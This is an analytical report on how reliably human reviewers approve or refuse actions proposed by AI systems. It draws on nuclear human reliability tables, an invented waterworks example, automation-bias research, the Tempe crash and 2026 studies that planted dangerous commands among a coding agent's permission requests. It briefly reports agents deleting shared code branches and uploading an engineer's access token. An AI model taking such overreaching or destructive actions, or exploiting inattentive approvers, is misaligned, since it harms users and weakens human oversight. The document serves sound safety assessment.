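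### Error tables from the nuclear industry

Nuclear engineers estimate these probabilities in more detail through human reliability analysis, the study of how human error contributes to a system's risk. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the method to a paper that Alan Swain presented in 1962. Swain and his colleagues spent the rest of that decade collecting data, mainly on the assembly of American nuclear weapons, and later adapted the method for power plants. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and published the final version in 1983. In 2012, Boring still called THERP the most widely used method.

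An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps and looks up a starting error probability for each one. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of skipping an item in a short written procedure at 0.003, or 0.001 if the worker ticks off each step. For lists of more than ten items, the figures are 0.01 and 0.003. The analyst then adjusts for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, training and the layout of displays. Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence, meaning that one failure can make the next more likely.

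A simpler descendant called SPAR-H shows how much the conditions can matter. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, give its starting values as 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions. In the worksheets that Kelly and Boring (2009) include in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, barely adequate time multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10, a poor display by 10 and high stress by 2. Together they multiply it by 200, but 200 × 0.01 is 2, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more conditions make matters worse, the analyst therefore uses a corrected formula:

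p = (n × s) ÷ (n × (s − 1) + 1)

Here n is the starting probability and s is the product of the multipliers. With n = 0.01 and s = 200, p is about 0.67. A diagnosis that goes wrong one time in a hundred under ordinary conditions would go wrong about two times in three under these conditions, even though the person's training hasn't changed.

### The chance that a checker misses someone else's error

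THERP also covers people who check other people's work, which is closer to what a reviewer does than answering an alarm. Swain and Guttmann give these estimates:

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 0.01 |

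They put wide margins around these values. The 0.10 could be from 0.05 to 0.5, and the 0.20 could be as high as 0.9. The value for a second person who repeats a routine check is 0.5, because people who know that somebody has already checked the work don't expect to find anything wrong.

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. The inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. They did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when the inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. A miss rate of 0.10 matches the best result in those studies. Swain and Guttmann considered that rate reasonable because checks in nuclear plants are usually less passive than checks on an assembly line and the errors are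 usually well defined. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has since compiled data from simulators, plant operations and experiments for a newer method, but expert judgement is still one of the method's sources.

The figures in the table also assume that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and then watch over the assembler's shoulder as he tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler looked at the inspector instead of the meter, and eventually the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who relied on the written procedure would have credited the inspector with catching 90% of errors and underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

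Supervisors get almost no credit in the common situation where they give an operator a single spoken instruction. If a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve and the operator forgets, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.90 probability that the supervisor will still believe the valve is open. Supervisors seldom check because operators fail to follow such instructions only about once in a thousand times. Swain and Guttmann recommend leaving the supervisor out of the calculation, since a reduction of one tenth is lost in rounding.

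### The arithmetic at the waterworks

Suppose the AI system at the waterworks makes 20,000 proposals a year, about 55 a day, and 1 in 2,000 is dangerous. The operators then face 10 dangerous proposals a year, ten times as many as the safety case assumed. If every one of them reaches an operator and every refusal works, the earlier formula for overdoses reduces to:

residual events per year = proposals per year × hazardous share × miss rate

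With the 0.1 that LOPA allows for alarms, a risk reduction factor of 10, the works can expect 20,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.1 = 1 overdose a year. With a miss rate of 0.864, a factor of about 1.2, it can expect 8.6. The 0.864 comes from people who were testing a coding agent, so it is only an illustration, not an estimate for waterworks operators.

Both results are far from the target of one overdose in 100 years. To meet it through approval alone, operators would have to miss no more than one dangerous proposal in 1,000, a hundredth of the failure rate that LOPA allows for a person.

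The works could add another layer of protection by having the gateway recalculate the fluoride level before each change and block any change that would exceed the limit. This would be similar to an instrumented permissive, a device that stops a valve from opening unless a measurement is in the right range. Bridges and colleagues give such a device a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01. If the gateway failed only 1% of the time, and operators missed 10% of the dangerous changes it let through, the works would have 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 overdoses a year, which is the target. If operators missed 86.4% instead, there would be an overdose about every 12 years. Both figures assume that dangerous proposals that get past the gateway are no harder for an operator to spot than other dangerous proposals.

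### Does the alarm credit transfer to approvals?

An alarm that qualifies for credit is rare, and it means that a measurement has already crossed a limit. The operator has to act, so a failure to respond is easy to see. The works gets about 18 approval requests in an eight-hour shift, and 1,999 out of 2,000 are harmless. Nothing has gone wrong yet when the operator decides. Approving a request takes one click and is nearly always right, so an operator who has stopped reading looks just like one who reads everything and finds no problem.

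In some nuclear methods, an alarm alone greatly reduces the estimated chance that an operator misses a reading. Boring and Gertman teach a set of decision trees from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. One tree gives the chance that an operator overlooks a reading. In most of its branches, a reading without an alarm is 20 times as likely to be overlooked as the same reading with one. High workload multiplies the chance by another five. A request window attracts attention, but it looks the same whether the proposal is safe or dangerous, so it doesn't work as an alarm for danger.

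Some other conditions for the credit are also hard to meet. An AI system may make a kind of mistake that no troubleshooting guide covers, and LOPA gives no credit for diagnosing novel faults. Bridges and colleagues ask for further calculation or testing if the operator gets no feedback that the response has worked, and an operator who refuses an AI system's proposal may never learn whether it was dangerous.

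Their own calculation method suggests how easily the credit could disappear. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by a practice factor, which for an operator who practises a response only a few times a year is approximately:

practice factor = (250 ÷ responses per year)^0.6

If five operators share the work, each sees about two dangerous proposals a year among 4,000 requests. Two responses a year give a factor of about 18 and a failure probability of 0.0145. Slight fatigue, which Bridges and colleagues regard as normal in the process industry, doubles this to 0.029. A boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies it by five, to 0.145. The operator would then earn no credit, because the probability is above 0.1. The boredom multiplier fits someone working through a long queue better than someone who gets 18 requests in a shift. The method is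 also meant for alarms, so the result is a reason for doubt and shouldn't be used as an estimate in a safety case.

**Low and high demand.** Engineers use different measures for safety functions that act rarely and those that act often. The international standard IEC 61508 classes a function as low-demand if it acts no more than once a year, like many pressure relief valves, and as high-demand if it acts more often, like car brakes. Engineers rate low-demand functions by their probability of failure on demand, because staff can test and repair the equipment between demands. They rate high-demand functions by failures per hour, because the function will probably be needed before the next test can find a fault.

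The alarm credit is a probability of failure on demand, supported by drills about once a year, which suits an alarm that sounds once in several years. At the works, 10 dangerous proposals arrive each year, so approval is a high-demand function even if only those proposals count as demands. If operators stopped reading requests in January and the drill was in December, about nine dangerous proposals would arrive before anyone noticed. The works should therefore state its claim as overdoses per year and support it with miss rates from ordinary shifts throughout the year.

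This comparison is limited because a broken valve stays broken until someone repairs it, while a distracted operator may be attentive again an hour later. But an operator's attention can also lapse for weeks, and the misses will then cluster.

A defender of the 0.1 figure can reply that a human check can earn credit even if it happens often. Swain and Guttmann's 0.10 is for routine monitoring, and their checkers also look at work that is usually correct. They give a hands-on check more credit, at 0.01. They reject the idea that workers who expect a check become so careless that the plant would do better without the checker. If routine human checks contribute to the safety of a nuclear plant, it would be odd to give an operator at a waterworks no credit.

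This reply shows that approval can earn credit, but the amount depends on what the operator does. Swain and Guttmann's estimates apply where the checker can directly observe whether something is right, without interpretation. They fit an operator who compares a predicted fluoride level with a written limit, and one who measures the current level independently comes close to a hands-on check. They don't apply to someone who reads "set pump 3 to 80%" and clicks "approve". Similarly, Swain and Guttmann estimate that a worker inspecting with a checklist overlooks a wrong setting 1% of the time when ticking each item while looking at it, but 10% of the time when looking at several items and then ticking them all. They assume that workers use checklists properly only half the time, and some reviewers of the draft thought even that was optimistic.

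Chemical engineers are also more sceptical than Swain and Guttmann that one person will catch another's mistake. Bridges and Clark normally give no credit for a check by a colleague or supervisor in the same workgroup, because trust builds quickly between people who work together. They make an exception for a group that shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find mistakes, and has audits and near-miss reports to show that it checks independently. An operator who sees 4,000 of an AI system's proposals a year, nearly all of them good, has plenty of opportunity to start trusting the system, even though it isn't a colleague.

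The rarity of dangerous proposals is harder to answer. The factory inspectors did badly when 1% of items were defective, and at the works only 0.05% of proposals are dangerous. If the operators caught only 30% of these, as the least successful of those inspectors did, there would be seven overdoses a year. A works that wants to claim 0.1 would need to give operators a written limit to check against and measure how many dangerous proposals they refuse when such proposals are as rare as in normal operation.

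## Why do reviewers stop noticing errors?

An operator at the invented waterworks sees about 4,000 proposals a year, of which two are dangerous. Psychologists have found several reasons why someone in that position might miss both. People overlook things that seldom appear, and their attention drifts during long, dull tasks. They also check a machine less often once it has worked well, follow its advice when their own instruments contradict it, and lose skills they no longer practise. These causes often act together, but removing one can leave the rest in place. Shorter shifts, for example, don't help an operator who has forgotten how to calculate a dose.

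### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Many researchers have since repeated the result. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found the same effect with letters, baggage X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

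Dangerous proposals at the works are rarer still, at 0.05%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied such low frequencies with data from millions of searches. The searchers were playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 27% is close to the 30% of defects that the least successful factory inspectors found. However, a game has low stakes, and spotting an object in a cluttered picture is harder than comparing a number with a written limit. The more useful finding for the works is that players adjusted to each item separately, so a reviewer who reliably catches the AI system's usual mistake may still miss an unusual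 one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the misses with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). Earlier research, including a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), found that the rarity of targets mostly changes the criterion. An affected operator could still tell a dangerous dose from a safe one, but would want stronger signs of trouble before refusing. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, so hiring experts doesn't remove the problem.

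Feedback appears to matter greatly. In some experiments with road hazards and blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. In simple sorting tasks without feedback, people may even see the rare category too often. Caruso and colleagues therefore pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test the role of feedback.

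It isn't obvious which of these conditions an approval step resembles. Reviewers seldom get a verdict on each decision, but they see the pump keep running normally after nearly every approval, so they probably learn that danger is rare. The pooled studies also can't show how large the effect would be at the works, because they had to use a target rate of at least 1% in the rare condition.

### Attention that drifts

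The classic demonstration of declining vigilance is Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s. People watched a pointer step round a plain dial for two hours and tried to report the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who watch computer networks for intruders, operate partly automated trains or control industrial processes.

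Mind wandering may help explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

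If this is right, rare dangers are hard to catch largely because looking for them is boring. But the participants reported their own lapses, and the experimenters couldn't assign people to daydream, so the result doesn't show how many misses would disappear if everyone stayed focused. The result also conflicts with the research on feedback, and the conflict is unresolved. Dewis and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, and the participants still missed more of the rare targets.

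People whose minds had wandered took longer to answer that there was no target. If operators spend 40 seconds on each approval request, that is therefore weak evidence that they read it.

Reviewing eighteen requests in a shift is unlike watching a dial for two hours, so vigilance may decline less at the works than it does in someone who answers a coding agent's prompts all afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly approve such prompts stop paying close attention to them. Experiments that plant dangerous requests among an agent's prompts measure the result more directly.

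### Complacency under reliable automation

An alert person may still neglect a machine because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of this in 1993. Their participants did several tasks at once and had to notice when an automated system failed at one of them. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures.

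When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so they could evidently see the failures when they looked. When they had other work to do, those who had seen steady performance seem to have turned their attention to that work. Complacency is therefore a different problem from boredom, and possibly more relevant to approvals, since most reviewers have other work. A developer writes code while the agent works, and an operator at a waterworks has filters and reservoirs to look after.

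Later work has supported the finding and shown some of its limits. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that experts as well as novices become complacent, that simple practice doesn't cure it, and that it occurs when several tasks compete for attention. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails.

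If a supplier halves the number of dangerous proposals, operators may also catch a smaller share of those that remain, so the works can't combine the new error rate with last year's catch rate in its safety case.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to rely on the absence of a warning from it, over other available information. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it. For example, an operator might approve a bad dose because the automated screen raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might approve a bad dose because the AI system recommended it, even though the fluoride meter shows that the dose is wrong.

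Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were never wrong.

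The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

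They did this even though they thought, on average, that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. All of them also remembered that the gauges were accurate. People can evidently depend on a machine that they believe is often wrong. This weakens the case for a popular remedy, which is to tell reviewers that the AI system makes mistakes.

European law relies partly on a similar kind of awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty falls on providers although the causes of the bias include both the system's design and the circumstances of its use. Knowing about one's own bias isn't quite the same as knowing that a machine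 is fallible, so Skitka's experiment doesn't prove the legal duty useless. Parasuraman and Manzey's review is more discouraging because it found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that teams are subject to it too.

The last row of the table shows that the aid improved performance overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Keeping it would be reasonable if only the average mattered. But a safety case for human approval depends on what happens when the AI system is wrong, and when the aid was wrong, the students who had it did much worse.

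The figures themselves shouldn't go into a safety case, because they come from students earning course credit, who worked under time pressure with an aid that failed on 12 events in 100. Later experiments suggest that people follow bad advice for different reasons. Some don't look at the other instruments, some look but discount what they see, and some look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Requiring an operator to open the fluoride display before approving would address only the failure to look. A persuasive written explanation from the AI system could make operators more likely to discount what the display shows.

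### Skill decay

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. But the operator must still step in when the machine fails, which is when the job is hardest.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. Users who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and beginners may never learn enough to judge the result. Research they cite found that experienced developers trusted a coding agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also felt distant from the code they had to review. Experts seem especially likely to rely too heavily on AI just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses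 an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

The evidence for skill decay among approvers is thinner than that for the other causes. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Some of the work they cite studied people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from refusing a dangerous command. Skill decay is plausible, but nobody can yet say how much it lowers a reviewer's catch rate in a year.

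Skill decay also differs from the other causes because paying more attention doesn't fix it. A waterworks operator who hasn't set a dose by hand for three years can still see that 4.3 is above a limit of 4.0, but might study a proposal for ten minutes without realising that its predicted level depends on a flow that is impossible at that time of night. Skills fade slowly, so a trial in the first month of operation wouldn't reveal the loss. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop: if developers train later models on users' approvals, careless approvals could make the next AI system worse.

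### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms and to give the operator time to take control.

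The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated from the cabin video that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

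She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She could respond quickly when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

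Investigators also blamed the company. Uber's self-driving unit had two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of the accident and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so after a report of misconduct. They still found 18 operators using phones in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's videos, and the company had rewarded her for good performance.

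The unit's safety argument thus relied on an attentive operator while the company removed the safeguards against inattention. The company could have tested this assumption, since the cameras were already recording how often operators looked at the road.

The operator was supervising the car rather than approving its actions. The car didn't alert her to the danger until it was too late, whereas a staged approval control pauses and prompts the reviewer for a decision. Her quick response to the earlier warning suggests that prompts can help, but that warning was unusual and required her to do something. If the car had prompted her for approval at every bend, and she had given it several thousand times without incident, she might have approved the next action without looking up.

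### When checking stops paying

So far, it may seem that reviewers who check too little are making a mistake, but sometimes checking less is the sensible choice. A reviewer gains from checking a proposal only if:

h × L × d > c

Here h is the chance that the proposal is hazardous, L is the harm that refusing it would prevent, d is the chance that checking finds the problem, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

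Suppose the works values the harm from an overdose at $50,000, a four-minute check costs $4 in staff time, and a check finds 90% of dangerous proposals. When one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous, a check is worth 1/2,000 × $50,000 × 0.9 = $22.50, well above its $4 cost. A check costs more than it is worth once fewer than one proposal in 11,250 is dangerous. The table assumes 20,000 proposals a year and operators who check every proposal when a check is worth more than it costs, and none otherwise.

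| Dangerous share | Dangerous proposals a year | Value of one check | Do operators check? | Overdoses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | $22.50 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 1.7 | $3.75 | No | 1.7 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | $2.25 | No | 1 |

An AI system that makes one-sixth as many dangerous proposals leads to more overdoses, because the operators stop checking. The system has to become ten times better before the town is as safe as it was at the start. Real operators wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, so the change would be more gradual, but their incentive to check would still weaken with every improvement.

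A poor display has a similar effect. If the request screen is so unclear that a check finds only 15% of dangerous proposals, a check is worth $3.75 even when one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous. Operators who then stop reading the requests may be right that reading them is nearly useless.

Moray and Inagaki objected to much of this research in 2000, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. An ideal observer with several things to watch would look at a reliable machine only occasionally, and so would miss some failures too. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. The example supports the objection, because operators who stop checking would save the works money. If one proposal in 12,000 is dangerous, checking everything would cost about $88,000 a year, including the overdoses that get through,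 and checking nothing would cost about $83,000.

The same defence partly applies to the effect of rare targets. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence as targets become rarer. If one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous, refusing on evidence that only slightly favours danger makes sense if missing an overdose is at least about 2,000 times as bad as refusing needlessly. In laboratory experiments, a miss is usually no worse for the participant than a false alarm.

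The defence doesn't cover every case. Nobody lets their mind wander because they have calculated the benefits, and skill decay isn't a decision about a particular proposal. Skitka's students believed the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, yet they followed most of its bad instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. The Tempe operator was risking other people's lives to watch television, which no reasonable estimate of the risk could justify.

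Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. An overdose that harmed a town could easily cost $5 million, so checking would be worthwhile as long as at least about one proposal in 1.1 million was dangerous. But the operator spends four minutes on every check and bears little of the town's loss. An operator who considers only their own time and losses will stop checking long before the town would want them to. The same applies to a developer who approves a command that could expose customers' data.

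A safety case doesn't have to settle the argument about blame, because it depends on the catch rate. Operators who check less may have done nothing wrong, but the claim that they refuse 99% of dangerous proposals is still false. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias is hard to prove in court, since many decisions have no known right answer to compare with the overseer's. At the works there is a right answer, so staff can count how many dangerous proposals the operators refuse. The cause matters when the works tries to improve the catch rate or predict whether it will last. If operators have sensibly cut back their checks because the AI system is so good, a lecture on vigilance won't restore the checks, and the next upgrade will probably reduce them further.

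## How often do people stop a dangerous action proposed by an AI agent?

The waterworks can measure how often its operators catch dangerous proposals by planting some and counting the refusals. In 2026, Anthropic ran this kind of test on people working with a coding agent, and they refused about one in seven dangerous commands. That is far below both the 99% in the waterworks' safety case and the 90% that chemical engineers allow for an operator who responds to alarms.

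### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Anthropic calls them developers in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

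The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran its automated screen, the classifier behind auto mode, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate did not change with session length.

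### How far to trust the 13.6%

Keeping the testers in the dark was sensible, because reviewers at work get no warning that a dangerous command is coming.

A bigger worry is that testers lose nothing if they approve the deletion of a folder in the test environment, and they may care mostly about finishing the session. They have much less reason to read the request than a developer with months of work on the disk that isn't backed up. The study had no comparison group of people working on their own projects, so nobody can say how much this matters.

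Other features of the test may have made the danger easier to spot than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and did not arise from the task, whereas real mistakes often do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository because it misread an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In such cases the agent is trying to solve the user's problem, and its command looks like a plausible next step.

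Each tester saw only one planted command, so two explanations remain possible. About one tester in seven may read every request while the rest read none, or every tester may read about one request in seven. An employer could find careful people to give the job to only if the first explanation is right. A second planted command per tester would have helped to distinguish the two.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refused 13.6% of all requests at random would have stopped the same share of dangerous commands without detecting any. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, the 5% of dangerous commands they refused late in a session was barely better than refusing at random. This comparison is rough because the two groups are different people doing different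 work.

The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, since nobody saw two planted commands. People who click quickly get through more requests, so the group that had already handled 50 or more may have contained more hasty people from the start. Placing the command at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation for much of the fall, and it fits the older research on complacency.

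### A much higher rate in another experiment

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants denied these seven actions 59.6% of the time.

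| | Anthropic's study | Yan's approval group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Requests per person | Varied, over 50 for some | 18 |
| Unwanted actions per person | 1 | 7 |
| What the request displayed | A command | A plain-language description |
| Unwanted actions refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Wanted actions refused | Not reported | 5.9% |

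The last row shows that Yan's participants refused unwanted actions about ten times as often as wanted ones, so they were not refusing at random. They spent only about eight seconds on each action.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were unwanted, and people find targets more easily when targets are common. Yan's participants also had little time to tire over eighteen requests, had no code to write while they decided, and read "permanently delete an old work timesheet" instead of a line of shell code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separately tested the effect of what a request displays, with 80 volunteers. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributes to the gap.

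The unwanted actions in Yan's study were also mostly mild, and refusal rates varied greatly between them. Participants refused 79% of the time when the assistant proposed a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it proposed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many participants may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call but approved it because it seemed useful. If so, their approval reflected a different opinion about the assistant's job, not a failure to notice a hazard.

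### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is poor evidence on its own that many users click through reflexively. Anthropic interprets the rate that way and may well be right, and the 39% rejection rate for plans fits that interpretation.

Imagine two operators at the waterworks who each receive 4,000 proposals a year, of which two are dangerous. The first reads them all and refuses only the two dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 99.95%. The second approves both dangerous proposals and refuses 120 harmless ones, mostly because they arrive at awkward moments, for an approval rate of 97%. The second operator looks more careful by approval rate, but the town would be much safer with the first.

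An approval rate is informative only if the reader also knows how many requests deserved refusal. The rise from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier to 97% could mean that users became more careless, or that the agent proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Planted commands can distinguish between these explanations, so the 13.6% figure is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

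Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third (33.6%) said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

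In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A high approval rate might therefore come from people who approve routine requests quickly and save their attention for risky ones, which would be a reasonable way to work. But a person has to notice that a request is a deletion before giving it extra attention, and many of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't notice or didn't care. The survey respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have grown less careful is higher than reported.

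Approval rates leave out actions that users are never asked to approve. Many Claude Code users write broad standing permissions. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users allow any shell command. Another 43% have a rule allowing an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives, which in practice permits nearly as much. The share of users with standing permissions for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

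Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a quarter of sessions have no approval step, and reviewers in the rest catch 13.6%. Human approval would then stop about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136), before accounting for any that standing permissions let through. The true figure could differ, because attentive users may be less likely to turn approval requests off. A safety case therefore needs to estimate how many dangerous commands reach a reviewer, as well as the reviewers' catch rate.

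### Harm in sessions already flagged for review

Anthropic studied how much damage people suffer in real work, which experiments with planted commands can't show. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant company-wide, irreversible harm.

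Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users mostly chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, so the comparison doesn't establish that manual approval lets through more than twice as much serious harm as auto mode. A cautious developer may prefer manual approval when working on a live database, where any mistake is serious, and auto mode for a weekend project. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both controls worked equally well.

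The two percentages are also hard to compare because both are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, 50 of which contained serious harm, and that the systems flagged all 50. If they flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,000 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, almost exactly the gap Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally risky.

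Even a real difference might not be the reviewers' fault, because a standing permission can let a harmful command run in a manual-approval session without anyone seeing it. To compare the two controls properly, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to a mode at random and grade a random sample from each. The existing figures count against the assumption that manual approval is obviously safer in practice, but they are much weaker evidence than the results from planted commands.

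### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints also show how approval was set up when something went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which AI agents misused their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Harm was confirmed in 158 cases. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

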